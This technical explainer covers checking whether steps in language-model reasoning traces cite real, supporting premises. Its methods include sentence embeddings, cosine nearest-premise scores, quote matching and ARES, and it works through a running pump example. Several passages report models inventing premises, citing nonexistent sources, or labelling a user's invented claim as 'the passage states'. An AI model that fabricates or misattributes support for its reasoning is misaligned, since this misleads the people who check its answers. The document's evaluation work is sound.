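# Detecting unsupported and nonexistent premise citations in model reasoning with sentence embeddings

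## Premise citations and sentence embeddings

A premise citation links a step in a language model's written reasoning to a statement that the model offers as support for it. For harder questions, many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before the answer. The question often comes with a text to reason from, such as a contract, a patient's record or a set of rules. The model may cite this text in its steps with a sentence number or a phrase like "according to the report". Readers can follow these citations to check the answer, but some point to statements that do not exist or do not support the step.

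A program can look for bad links with little computation by using sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that loosely represents a sentence's meaning, in that sentences on similar topics get similar lists. The program computes an embedding for every step and for every sentence of the source (the text the model received), finds the source sentence closest to each step, and flags the steps that are far from all of them. How useful these flags are depends on which kinds of bad link occur, how common they are, and what "close" means here.

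### Five steps about two pumps

Suppose that the source consists of three sentences:

- P1: Every pump that fails inspection is shut down.
- P2: Pump A failed inspection.
- P3: Pump B was inspected on 3 March.

A model reasons from them and writes five steps, with the premises it cites in brackets:

- (a) Pump A failed inspection [P2].
- (b) So pump A is shut down [P1, P2].
- (c) Pump B failed inspection [P3].
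- (d) The operator reported a leak [P4].
- (e) Pump A did not fail inspection [P2].

Step (a) repeats P2, so P2 directly supports it. Step (b) is deduced from P1 and P2 together. Neither states it, but anyone who accepts both must also accept (b), a relation logicians call entailment. Later steps may build on (b), so the word "premise" covers earlier steps as well as source sentences.

The citation in (c) is misattributed. P3 exists and concerns pump B and an inspection, but it gives a date and no result. The citation in (d) is nonexistent because the source ends at P3. Step (e) contradicts P2, the real sentence it cites. This is also a misattribution, since P2 does not support the step. It deserves a separate name because the source rules out (e) but leaves (c) open, as pump B may well have failed.

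(c) still fails under that last possibility. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separate factuality (whether a claim is correct) from source faithfulness (whether the supplied evidence supports it). A true statement from outside the document can fail the second test. They also point out that a missing source is already a failure when the task requires support from a supplied text, but in an open search of the world's knowledge, a claim may be true even if nobody has found a page that confirms it.

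Step (d) cites a premise, P4, that does not exist, and it reports a leak that no sentence of the source mentions. Either fault can occur without the other. If the model had written "Pump A failed inspection [P4]", only the label would be wrong, and a simple look-up in the list of premises would catch it without embeddings. If it had written "The operator reported a leak" with no label, there would be nothing to look up, and only comparing the claim's content with the source could reveal the problem.

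A citation can also be incomplete. "Pump A is shut down [P1]" leaves out P2, so the step does not follow from what it cites, though it does follow from the source. People often do this. Among the human-written derivations in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), 230 claims did not follow from their cited premises, but 191 of them (83%) did follow when tested against all the problem's original premises. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) finds a similar pattern in clinical answers that models support with verbatim quotes. The attached quotes fully established 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims, and that share rose to 85.1% when another model searched the sections Claude had read for the missing evidence. Those are claims in answers, not reasoning steps, and the searching model could err, but both results suggest that a bad citation is weak evidence of an unsupported claim.

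A step can also rest on ordinary knowledge. *VeriCoT* (2025), which describes a method for checking reasoning with formal logic, allows premises from common sense ("a father is a parent") as well as from the problem and its documents. P1 to P3 don't support a step such as "a pump that is shut down moves no water", but few readers would object to it. Whether a check should flag it depends on how strictly the task limits the model to the source.

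### What these errors are not

Yu and colleagues record reasoning failures in five fields. Field U, for unsupported premises, covers statements used in the reasoning that are absent from the evidence, out of date, or drawn from the wrong retrieved material. Steps (c), (d) and (e) belong there. Invalid inferences go in a separate field, I. The other three fields cover errors that later steps reuse, answers that contradict the visible trace, and system actions that break a policy fixed in advance.

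An invalid inference would be "Only pumps that fail inspection are shut down [P1]". P1 is a real premise in the model's input, but it does not rule out shutting down a pump for some other reason. Readers can repair an unsupported premise by going back to the source, and an invalid inference by checking the logic. The two errors can be hard to tell apart. Step (c), for example, could be a misreport of P3 or a bad inference from "inspected" to "failed". When two annotators in Yu's team independently labelled 334 steps, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.65 for unsupported premises and 0.73 for invalid inferences, which is decent but leaves many disputed cases.

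The user may also supply the false premise. If someone asks "Given that pump B leaked, which pumps are shut down?", a model that reasons from the leak is relying on the user's claim. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) illustrates this with a problem that contains no prices. Asked for the total "given that" Jones was born in Ohio, a model answered that it could not be determined. Asked for the total "given that" Jones sells each item for $3, it multiplied by 14 and answered $42. Using the user's premise becomes a citation error only when the model attributes it to the source. Models sometimes did this on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, by writing "The passage states" before the invented premise. A similarity check that counts the question as part of the source will miss this error, because the invented premise has a perfect match in the question.

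Longer deliberation gives only limited protection against such questions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), which concerns general knowledge rather than a supplied text, reasoning models were on average 2–11% more accurate than non-reasoning counterparts. In 43% of the sampled failures, the models left out contrary evidence, presented the supporting side selectively or misrepresented facts.

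Finally, the model may write step (a) and correctly cite P2, but reach its answer by some other route. Its reasoning then lacks what Yu and colleagues call process faithfulness, which means that the displayed reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer. Comparing the embeddings of two texts can't show whether reasoning has this property. Testing for it requires an experiment, such as altering the premise and checking whether the answer changes.

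### How often models make unsupported claims

Canoğlu and Qara (2026) ran the closest large-scale counterpart to the pump example in *Prove What You Can*. They gave five current models logic problems with numbered premises and had each model list, for every step, the premises and earlier steps it relied on. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, then tested whether each step followed from its list. It rejected 15.0% of steps on FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in fairly natural English, compared with 5.0% on ProofWriter and 4.7% on ProverQA, whose problems are generated.

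Some of the rejected steps rely on knowledge that the premises do not contain. In one problem, DeepSeek V4 Flash applied rules about restaurants to Subway, though no premise identifies Subway as a restaurant. In another, a model moved from "Beijing is located in Northern China" to "Beijing is not located in southern China", which is reasonable but needs an extra premise. The prover checks a translation of each step into formal logic, and a poor translation can cause it to reject a correct step, so the 15% is not a rate of bad citations. Canoğlu and Qara do not treat a rejection as proof of an error.

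Their set-up also puts an upper limit on the rate of nonexistent citations. Before any proving, their software checked that each response was well formed and that every cited premise existed. Only 34 of 4,085 responses (0.8%) needed correction for any reason, so models hardly ever cite a nonexistent premise when the premises are numbered and the output format is fixed.

Models reasoning in free prose sometimes assert premises they were not given. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave models graph-colouring puzzles, in which each point must be assigned a colour so that no two connected points share one. The prompt listed every connection. Every model whose reasoning was readable sometimes asserted connections missing from the list, then reasoned quite coherently from the wrong graph. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly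 declared a puzzle impossible 39 times in the mathematical wording, and in 33 of those cases it would have been right had its invented connections been real. For Grok 3 Mini at low effort, the figure was 17 of 143. These models date from early 2025, so the proportions have probably changed since, but the puzzles remain a clear example because each asserted connection can be checked against the list.

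Chemistry offers the same advantage, since software can look up whether a molecule contains a given group of atoms. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, extracted such claims from reasoning traces and searched the relevant structures for each group. They counted a claim as fabricated if the group appeared neither in the input nor in the model's predicted molecule, nor in the reference answer where one existed. They then followed one model, Chem-R, through its training:

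| Stage of training | Share of claims fabricated |
|---|---|
| Backbone model, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After fine-tuning on chemical reasoning | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers | 22.6% |
| After training that rewarded a correct answer only if the trace had no fabrications | 4.3% |

The third row shows that rewarding correct answers did not improve the intermediate claims, and on one task about 31% of Chem-R's exactly correct responses still contained a fabrication. The table may also understate the share of claims without support in the input, because a group that appears in the model's own predicted molecule isn't counted as a fabrication, even if the input gave no reason to expect it.

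In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how two small models reason over ordinary text, using NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged every sentence of each reasoning trace against the article. Only 6% of the traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 28% of those from Qwen3-1.7B had no sentences the judge considered unfaithful. The rates for final answers were much higher, at 67% and 92%.

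Those figures look far worse than the chemistry ones, but much of the gap arises because a single unfaithful sentence makes a whole trace fail, and traces are long. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of being unfaithful, only 13% of 40-sentence traces would be clean. Nie and colleagues also note that some of the unfaithful sentences are transitions or asides. When they kept only the sentences that mattered most for the answer, the share of clean traces rose to 39% and 53%. The judge is also a model and makes mistakes.

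Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, report that 25–55% of reasoning sentences contained a hallucinated fact. Their models were answering from memory, without the source text, so the figure is no guide to how often a model misreports a source it can read.

### What a sentence encoder does

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector, usually of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. It first splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), then computes a vector for each token that depends on the surrounding words, so "pump" gets a different vector in "pump A failed" than in "pump the tyres". Many encoders then average the token vectors into one sentence vector.

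Averaging alone works poorly unless the network was trained for it. In *GLoC-EHR*, a system that reasons over patient records, Shin and Kim (2026) represented descriptions of medical concepts with averaged vectors from an ordinary language model. The vectors bunched together in a few directions, which made unrelated descriptions look alike. This problem is called anisotropy, and they corrected it afterwards by recentring and rescaling the vectors. Sentence encoders generally deal with it in training.

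The standard method is contrastive training. The trainers collect pairs of sentences that belong together, such as paraphrases, questions with their answers, or a sentence and another that it entails. They feed the encoder a batch of *N* pairs, and for each first sentence *aᵢ* its true partner *bᵢ* competes with the partners of all the others. A common loss for pair *i*, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

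$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(a_i, b_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(a_i, b_j)/\tau)}$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and τ is a small constant, the temperature, that magnifies differences in similarity. If τ is 0.05, the true partner has a cosine of 0.80 and the only rival has 0.50, the fraction is about 0.998 and the loss is almost zero, so this pair barely changes the encoder. If the rival's cosine is 0.75 instead, the fraction drops to 0.73 and the loss rises to 0.31. Training then adjusts the network to move the partner closer and the rival further away. Over millions of pairs, related sentences end up near each other.

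The training pairs determine which sentences the encoder treats as related. If the negative examples are random sentences on other subjects, the encoder learns to distinguish topics. It gets little training in distinguishing "failed inspection" from "did not fail inspection" unless the trainers deliberately include such near misses among the negative examples.

Cosine similarity itself is simple. It divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

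$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

For *u* = (3, 4) and *v* = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling *u* to (6, 8) doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on direction. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. The cosine is not a probability, and 0.8 from one encoder may not indicate the same degree of similarity as 0.8 from another.

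Cosine similarity is also symmetric, while support can run in only one direction. "Pump A failed inspection on 3 March" entails "Pump A failed inspection", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one. The cosine is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a step that drops a detail from a step that adds an unsupported one.

The check described at the start gives each step a nearest-premise score, which is the highest cosine similarity between the step and any source sentence. A low score is a reason to suspect the step. Some researchers average these scores over a whole chain.

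### Recall, precision and the base rate

Suppose a check runs on 1,000 steps, 50 of which are unsupported. It catches 90% of the unsupported steps and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported steps | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supported steps | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsupported steps that the check flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of supported steps that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 45 of 140, or 32%. About two in three flags are false alarms, despite the high recall and low false positive rate, because supported steps outnumber unsupported ones by 19 to 1. Accuracy is even less useful, because the check classifies 900 of the 1,000 steps correctly, while a program that never flagged anything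 would classify 950 correctly.

Recall and the false positive rate depend on where the user sets the threshold between suspicious and acceptable scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported step gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the check in the table produced only a flag or no flag, its AUROC would be 0.90.

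Precision depends on the share of steps that are unsupported, but AUROC does not. If a check with the same 90% detection rate and 10% false-positive rate were applied to the chemistry claims of Li and colleagues, 83% of its flags would be right on the backbone model, where 34.7% of claims were fabricated. On the model whose reward penalised fabrications, where 4.3% were fabricated, 29% would be right. The check would be no worse on the second model, but a person reading its flags would spend most of their time on claims that were not fabricated.

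## Extracting the citations from a reasoning trace

The five pump steps came in a convenient form, with one claim per step and a label in brackets. A model reasoning in free prose might write this instead:

> Let me check each pump. According to P2, pump A failed inspection, so it is shut down. Pump B was inspected on 3 March. It failed too. So pump B is also shut down. P4 adds that the operator reported a leak.

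Before a program can compare a reasoning trace with the source, it has to determine where each step begins and ends, which steps make a claim that the source should support, what pronouns such as "it" refer to, and which statements may serve as premises. Mistakes at this stage are hard to undo later because the encoder processes only the sentences it is given.

### Splitting the trace

Splitting at full stops gives six sentences, but the second contains two claims, steps (a) and (b) in the original list. If the program doesn't separate them, one vector has to represent both. This does little harm here because both claims are true. It does more harm with "Pump A failed inspection, and the operator reported a leak", where the half copied from P2 can bring the whole sentence's vector close to the source's and hide the invented half.

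Splitting the text too finely causes the opposite error. The sentence "If pump B failed inspection, it is shut down" follows from P1. Splitting it at the comma and dropping "if" produces the claim "pump B failed inspection", which was only a condition in the original sentence and which the source does not support. A splitter that works below the sentence level therefore has to keep words like "if", "suppose" and "not" attached to the claims they apply to.

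*Verifiable by Construction* describes a full extraction procedure, though for clinical answers rather than reasoning traces. The program first removes headings and list numbers. It then records the position of each citation marker and cuts the marker out, because punctuation inside a quote would otherwise create false sentence boundaries. It divides the remaining text with a standard sentence splitter and drops anything under 15 characters. Finally, a language model picks out the sentences that state a clinical claim.

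The length rule is sensible for polished answers, but reasoning traces are often terse. The rule would discard the 14-character step "It failed too.", which contains the pump trace's most important error.

### Choosing the steps to check

A remark such as "Let me check each pump" makes no claim, so there is nothing to check against the source. Leaving such remarks in adds false alarms, as in the NewsQA traces. Background knowledge, such as "a pump that is shut down moves no water", makes a claim, but not about the source. Deductions also need separate treatment because they may rest on several premises at once.

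Reasoning models also retract claims. A trace may contain "Pump B failed. Wait, P3 only gives a date." The first sentence is unsupported, but the model immediately withdraws it. An evaluator can ignore the withdrawn step when checking whether the answer is well grounded, but should keep it when counting how often the model misreads its source.

Sorting steps in this way usually takes another language model, which reduces the savings from using embeddings. The sorter's mistakes are also easy to miss, because no later step checks a claim that it has labelled a remark. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the filter kept 568 of GPT-5-mini's 574 sentences for evaluation but only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792. This was partly because Haiku often put the quoted evidence directly into its response, which left little of the claim once the program had removed the markers.

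### Pronouns and the source text

"It failed too" means that pump B failed. If the program does not replace "it", the vector represents only that something failed, and the only source sentence that reports an actual failure is P2, which is about pump A. If the program wrongly replaces "it" with "pump A", the step becomes nearly a copy of P2 and looks fully supported. Only the correct replacement gives "Pump B failed inspection", which the source does not state.

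The source needs the same care. "It was inspected on 3 March" is a poor candidate premise if only the previous sentence names pump B. A list entry can be even less complete. Under the heading "Failed inspection", the entry "Pump A" conveys P2, but neither line does so alone. The program can rewrite such text as self-contained sentences, but it should also keep the original wording, because an accurate quotation will not match the rewritten version.

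After splitting, and with the pronouns correctly replaced, the pump trace looks like this:

| Unit | Kind | Premise named | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let me check each pump | Remark | None | None |
| Pump A failed inspection | Claim about the source | P2 | P2 |
| Pump A is shut down | Deduction | None | P1, P2 |
| Pump B was inspected on 3 March | Claim about the source | None | P3 |
| Pump B failed inspection | Claim about the source | None | Not in the source |
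| Pump B is shut down | Deduction | None | P1 and the unsupported step above |
| The operator reported a leak | Claim about the source | P4 | Not in the source |

### Looking up numbered and quoted premises

Two units cite premises, P2 and P4. The program searches the premise list for both, finds P2 and reports P4 as nonexistent. This look-up needs no embedding, but it establishes only that P2 exists, not whether P2 supports the claim.

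Matching a label to its claim is less straightforward, because a label can come before the claim, as "According to P2" does, or after it, as a bracketed number usually does. *Verifiable by Construction* credits each label to the nearest claim sentence before it. By that rule, GPT-4.1-mini cited something for 49.6% of its claims. When a label could cover up to three preceding claims, the figure rose to 83.5%, because this model tends to collect its citations at the end of the answer. Claude Opus 5 puts them next to its claims, and its figure rose only from 98.0% to 98.3%, even when a label could cover up to five.

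If the model quotes the source, the program can search for the quoted words. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) applied such a test to 14 open-weight models. The models had to copy the phrases that expressed emotion in transcribed speech, without changing them, a task that did not involve premises or reasoning. The test removes punctuation from the copied phrase and the transcript, puts both in lower case, and counts the phrase as hallucinated if it does not then appear exactly in the transcript.

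Three small models did worst on single sentences. The share of phrases absent from the text was 16.3% for Phi-4-mini, 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3% for Llama 3.2 3B. When models instead reproduced the whole text and marked the emotional phrases within it, the rates were 5% or lower. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters were tested this way, so their size may explain the difference.

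Llama 3.1 8B's result is odd because, in a preliminary trial, the model reproduced passages of simple sentences without error. Its mistakes appeared when it also had to choose what to copy and the text was real speech, which is messier.

A text search can also catch errors that a capable model misses. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models notice wrong citations in legal writing. Its harder errors cite the wrong page of the right case, so the subject still fits. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of these. In 92% of its misses where the passage contained a verbatim quote, the quoted words were not on the cited page.

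### Formatting, paraphrase and looser matching

A failed search does not prove that the model invented a quotation. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark on professional codes of ethics, a judge model quotes the part of an answer that breaks a rule. A strict search found 62.3% of 1,343 quoted fragments. The other 506 failed for different reasons:

| Reason the search failed | Fragments |
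|---|---|
| The judge left out formatting symbols | 288 |
| The judge shortened or reordered the words | 133 |
| The fragment was not in the answer | 85 |

Only 17% of the rejected fragments were actually missing. Ignoring the formatting symbols would raise that share to 39%. The storage format can also cause matches to fail. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) searched for 5.4 million quotes about plants and animals and found 90.1% of them word for word. Some of the rest failed to match because the database stored quotation marks with an added backslash.

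Normalising both texts removes many of these false alarms, but it can also remove differences that matter. If the program deletes all punctuation, as in SEER's test, "1.5 bar" and "15 bar" become the same string. Deleting punctuation hardly matters for emotional phrases in speech, but the program should keep decimal points and minus signs when it compares pump pressures or drug doses.

Paraphrase is harder to handle. If the model writes that, according to P2, "pump A did not pass inspection", an exact search fails even though the meaning is right. Because quotation marks indicate the source's exact words, the failed search shows that the model misquoted P2, but not that the claim lacks support. Without quotation marks, the model is attributing only the content to P2, so exact matching is the wrong test.

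Several systems therefore search in stages. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) first looks for an identical sentence, then for one that contains the quoted text or is contained in it, and finally for one that shares enough words with it. *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS* (2026) also begins with an exact search. If that fails and the quote has at least five tokens, it compares the quote with stretches of the page and accepts the best match if its score is at least 0.8.

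*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges how new a scientific paper is, aligns the words of the quote and the source and computes

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here *M* is the number of matches between the two texts, and *T* is the total number of tokens in both. The system accepts quotes whose confidence score exceeds 0.6. If it has judged that earlier work refutes a paper's novelty but has no verified quote to support this, it withdraws the judgement.

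Loose matching tolerates reversals of meaning as well as typing errors. "Pump A failed inspection" and "Pump A passed inspection" share three of their four words, so the formula gives 6/8, or 0.75. Inserting "not" into a 20-word sentence gives 40/41, or 0.98. Such a match is useful for finding the sentence the model was probably citing, but a separate test must decide whether that sentence supports the step.

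Ellipses have a similar weakness. *Verifiable by Construction* accepts a quote with an ellipsis if its fragments appear in the source in the right order, ignoring fragments under ten characters and requiring at least two others. "Every pump … is shut down" would pass as a quotation of P1, although it leaves out the condition that the pump must fail inspection. ("Every pump" has exactly ten characters.)

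The tolerance a check needs depends on the model. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's clinical quotes matched character for character, and allowing for formatting and ellipses raised this to 69.0%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 99.5% and 100%. With a model like that, nearly every failed search is worth examining, but few errors will be quotes that the search can't find.

### Finding premises the model does not name

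Most units in the pump trace name no premise, so the program has to infer which ones they rely on. It can take the closest source sentence, which gives the nearest-premise score, or it can ask a language model. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) tests the language-model approach on mathematical solutions. It defines a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. For "pump A is shut down", the set would be P1 and P2, but not P3, because the step can be verified without it. Since the definition covers only earlier steps, a check against a source has to put the source sentences at the start of the list.

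One way to find a step's premises is to show the model the question, all the steps so far and the new step, and have it list the premises in a single reply. Another is to have it judge each earlier step separately, so the number of calls grows with the square of the number of steps. In tests, the extra calls brought little benefit. On correct solutions to school-level problems, judging steps separately raised GPT-4o's recall of premises from 93.7% to 99.0%, but lowered precision from 89.4% to 75.3%. The model often marked a premise of a premise as if the new step relied on it directly.

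To test this, the researchers built a dataset called PERL from four collections of maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions. The researchers sampled correct and incorrect solutions, and GPT-4o planted errors in correct ones to produce a third group. OpenAI's o1-preview then labelled the premises and errors. When two of the researchers inspected 71 samples, they disagreed with the premise labels in four and the error labels in five. The scores therefore measure agreement with o1-preview's labels, which seem to have been right most of the time.

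Recall here means the share of a step's labelled premises that the model finds, not the share of unsupported steps that a check flags. Mukherjee and colleagues report 90% recall even for open models. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 96–98% across the four collections, but Qwen 2.5 7B reached only 60–73%. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about recall than precision because an extra premise does little harm, while a missing one can make a sound step look unsupported.

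Next, Mukherjee and colleagues asked models to find the errors. In the baseline, the model received the whole solution up to the current step. In the new procedure, it checked the step's arithmetic with no context and its logic against the linked premises alone. A program then followed the links to find what they call accumulation errors, which are steps that are valid in themselves but depend on a wrong step. They report that the new procedure raised accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o, for instance, went from 68.5% to 79.8% on the school-level problems.

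The largest improvement was on accumulation errors. In incorrect solutions to those problems, GPT-4o's accuracy on accumulation errors rose from 13.2% to 44.9%, so it still missed more than half. The procedure also made models more likely to flag correct work as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on correct solutions fell from 91.9% to 65.4%, and its overall accuracy on the harder competition problems fell from 60.2% to 54.9%.

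A model may link a claim to a premise that doesn't support it. For example, if asked what "pump B failed inspection" relies on, a model could reasonably choose P3 because it is the only source sentence about pump B. The program needs to allow "none" as an answer and must still test any premise the model selects.

### Keeping wrong steps out of the premises

"Pump B is shut down" follows from P1 if pump B failed inspection. The model's first error was to claim, one step earlier, that it did. If every earlier step counts as a premise, the check will flag that claim but approve the shutdown step, along with anything else the model infers from the claim.

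Allowing only source sentences as premises avoids this problem but makes long derivations harder to check. Later steps may be many deductions away from the source, and a checker that can't use the intermediate results has to reconstruct them all at once.

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, take a middle course with a method called ARES, which lets an earlier step serve as a premise only to the extent that it has itself passed. An entailment model, here a language model prompted for the purpose, estimates the probability that the current premises entail the next step. The program then adds the step to the premises with that probability and moves on. It runs through the chain many times, and a step's score is its average over the *N* runs:

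$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\left(\text{premises admitted in run } i,\ \text{step } k\right)$$

Here *E* is the probability from the entailment model. Suppose it is 0.05 for "pump B failed inspection". About 5% of runs then include that step as a premise. For "pump B is shut down", *E* is 1 in those runs and, we assume, 0 in the others. Its score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, so a threshold would flag both steps. A check that accepted all earlier steps would have given the second step a score of 1.

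You et al. tested the method on two existing sets of model-written reasoning, PRMBench and DeltaBench, and on two datasets they built themselves. ClaimTrees contains chains of abstract rules with one rule removed, so a step that relies on that rule cites a nonexistent premise. CaptainCookRecipes is built in much the same way, but with missing ingredients. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives sound and unsound steps equal weight. The entailment model was GPT-4o-mini.

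| Dataset | Only verified steps (ARES) | All earlier steps | Source only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.484 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.594 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.619 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.589 |

On the first two datasets, including earlier steps as premises clearly helps, and filtering them adds little. You et al. explain that errors propagate less in natural reasoning and that annotators do not always mark the consequences of an error. On the other two datasets, including unfiltered earlier steps is worse than including none. In one ClaimTrees chain, a step used a rule "AZ → SG" that was not on the list, and the next step applied a real rule to the result. That second step scored 1.00 with all earlier steps as premises and 0.00 with ARES.

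ARES averages 72.1% over the four datasets, 8.2 points above competing methods according to You and colleagues. On long synthetic chains it reaches 90.3%, a 27.6-point lead. Those chains suit ARES unusually well because their rules are explicit and every error spreads to later steps. On PRMBench, asking GPT-4o-mini to judge the whole chain worked as well as ARES (0.643).

The method also takes far more computation than comparing embeddings. For a chain of ten steps, it needs 265 runs to guarantee with 90% confidence that every score is within 0.1 of its true value, although the program can reuse repeated judgements. ARES also assumes the claims are already separated, so it can't detect an error in one half of a badly split step.

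A similarity check can use the admission rule by adding a step to the list of premises only after it passes. The list is then only as reliable as the check. You et al. found that ARES helps only if the entailment model already judges single steps well. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the entailment model, ARES scored 0.498 on DeltaBench, below the 0.579 from using the source alone. A similarity check will admit a false step that closely resembles a source sentence, and that step will then support whatever the reasoning model deduces from it.

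## Scoring a step by its most similar source sentence

After extraction, the program has a list of self-contained claims from the trace and a list of sentences from the source. The similarity check itself takes only a few lines of code. For a trace of *N* steps and a source of *T* sentences, the program:

1. runs the encoder on every step and every source sentence, which gives *N* + *T* vectors;
2. computes the cosine between each step and each source sentence, which fills a table with *N* rows and *T* columns;
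3. keeps the highest value in each row, the nearest-premise score, and records which sentence produced it.

Here is that table for three of the pump steps. The similarities are illustrative, except for the 1.00, which any encoder would give two identical sentences.

| Step | P1 | P2 | P3 | Nearest-premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pump A failed inspection | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 (P2) |
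| (c) Pump B failed inspection | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 (P2) |
| (d) The operator reported a leak | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 (P2) |

Every row has a maximum, so the program returns a nearest sentence, P2, even for (d), which is unrelated to all three source sentences. Recording P2 is still useful because a person reviewing the flag can immediately see the closest match in the source.

Most of the computing time goes to the encoder, which runs once per sentence. A 40-step trace and a 200-sentence source need 240 runs, which the program can process in batches. Comparing every step with every source sentence takes 8,000 cosines. With vectors of 768 numbers, that is about six million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. If several traces concern the same source, the program can store the source vectors and reuse them.

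An entailment model usually reads both sentences together, so checking every pair would take 8,000 runs. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) describes a method that avoids separate runs for each pair in a related task, comparing several answers that a model gives to the same question. The method encodes all the answers in one batch and calculates their similarities from the vectors, whereas an earlier method ran an entailment model on each pair.

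### The cited premise and the whole source

The algorithm above ignores citations. If a step cites a premise, the program can also compare the step with that premise alone by reading one cell of the table instead of the whole row.

Step (c) cites P3, and its similarity to P3 is 0.79. The most similar sentence in the source is P2, at 0.88. Both values are fairly high, so neither is likely to flag the step, but comparing them shows that the cited sentence is not the nearest one. P3 concerns the right pump but gives no result, while P2 gives the result for the wrong pump. Such a mismatch is only a hint of an error, because a correct step can also cite a sentence that is not the nearest. Step (b) correctly cites both P1 and P2, and only one of them can be nearest.

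Step (d) cites P4, which does not exist, so there is no cell to read. Comparing (d) with every source sentence also shows that none of them resembles its claim. The same comparison would match the mislabelled step "Pump A failed inspection [P4]" to P2 with a score of 1.00.

The whole-source comparison also becomes more lenient as the source grows, because each added sentence is another chance for a high score. Suppose each source sentence has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.6 with an unsupported step, independently of the others. The chance that at least one sentence does so is then about 10% for a 10-sentence source and 87% for a 200-sentence source. The comparison with a cited premise doesn't have this problem, because the number of candidates doesn't depend on the source's length.

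Researchers who study AI search engines compare answers with the pages they cite. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) compares every sentence of a cited page with every sentence of the answer and keeps the highest cosine similarity for that page. It treats a score of 0.9 or more as a sign that the page's content went directly into the answer. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) computes its "citation grounding score" the same way. The stated reason is that an engine often uses only a few sentences of a long page.

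One score per page is enough to estimate whether the engine used the page, but not to check individual claims, because a single copied sentence gives the page a high score even if every other sentence citing the page is wrong.

### ROSCOE's alignment scores

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, gave an early formulation of the nearest-premise score for reasoning chains. ROSCOE is a suite of 18 automatic scores that run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Its core is an alignment value for each step *hᵢ* against the source sentences *s₁* to *s_T*:

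$$\alpha_i = \frac{1 + \max_{j} \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

The formula converts the cosine's range of −1 to 1 into a range of 0 to 1. This keeps the steps in the same order, from most to least suspicious, but halves the gap between any two of their scores. A step whose embedding is at right angles to that of every source sentence has a cosine of 0 but still gets an alignment value of 0.5.

Unrelated sentences often have cosines well above 0, so a step unrelated to the source usually scores above 0.5 on ROSCOE's scale, which maps a cosine of 0 to 0.5. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) compares written explanations of whether a drug caused a side effect. Explanations that answered unrelated questions had cosines of about 0.30–0.40, which would be 0.65–0.70 on ROSCOE's scale.

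Other encoders and texts give different ranges. In *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism* (2026), irrelevant pairs scored about 0.10–0.25 and relevant pairs about 0.65–0.75. *ReGround* (2026) links reviewers' comments on a paper to the passages, figures and tables they refer to, and the correct pairs have an average cosine of only 0.377. A cosine of 0.35 could therefore indicate unrelated text in the drug study but a correct pair in *ReGround*.

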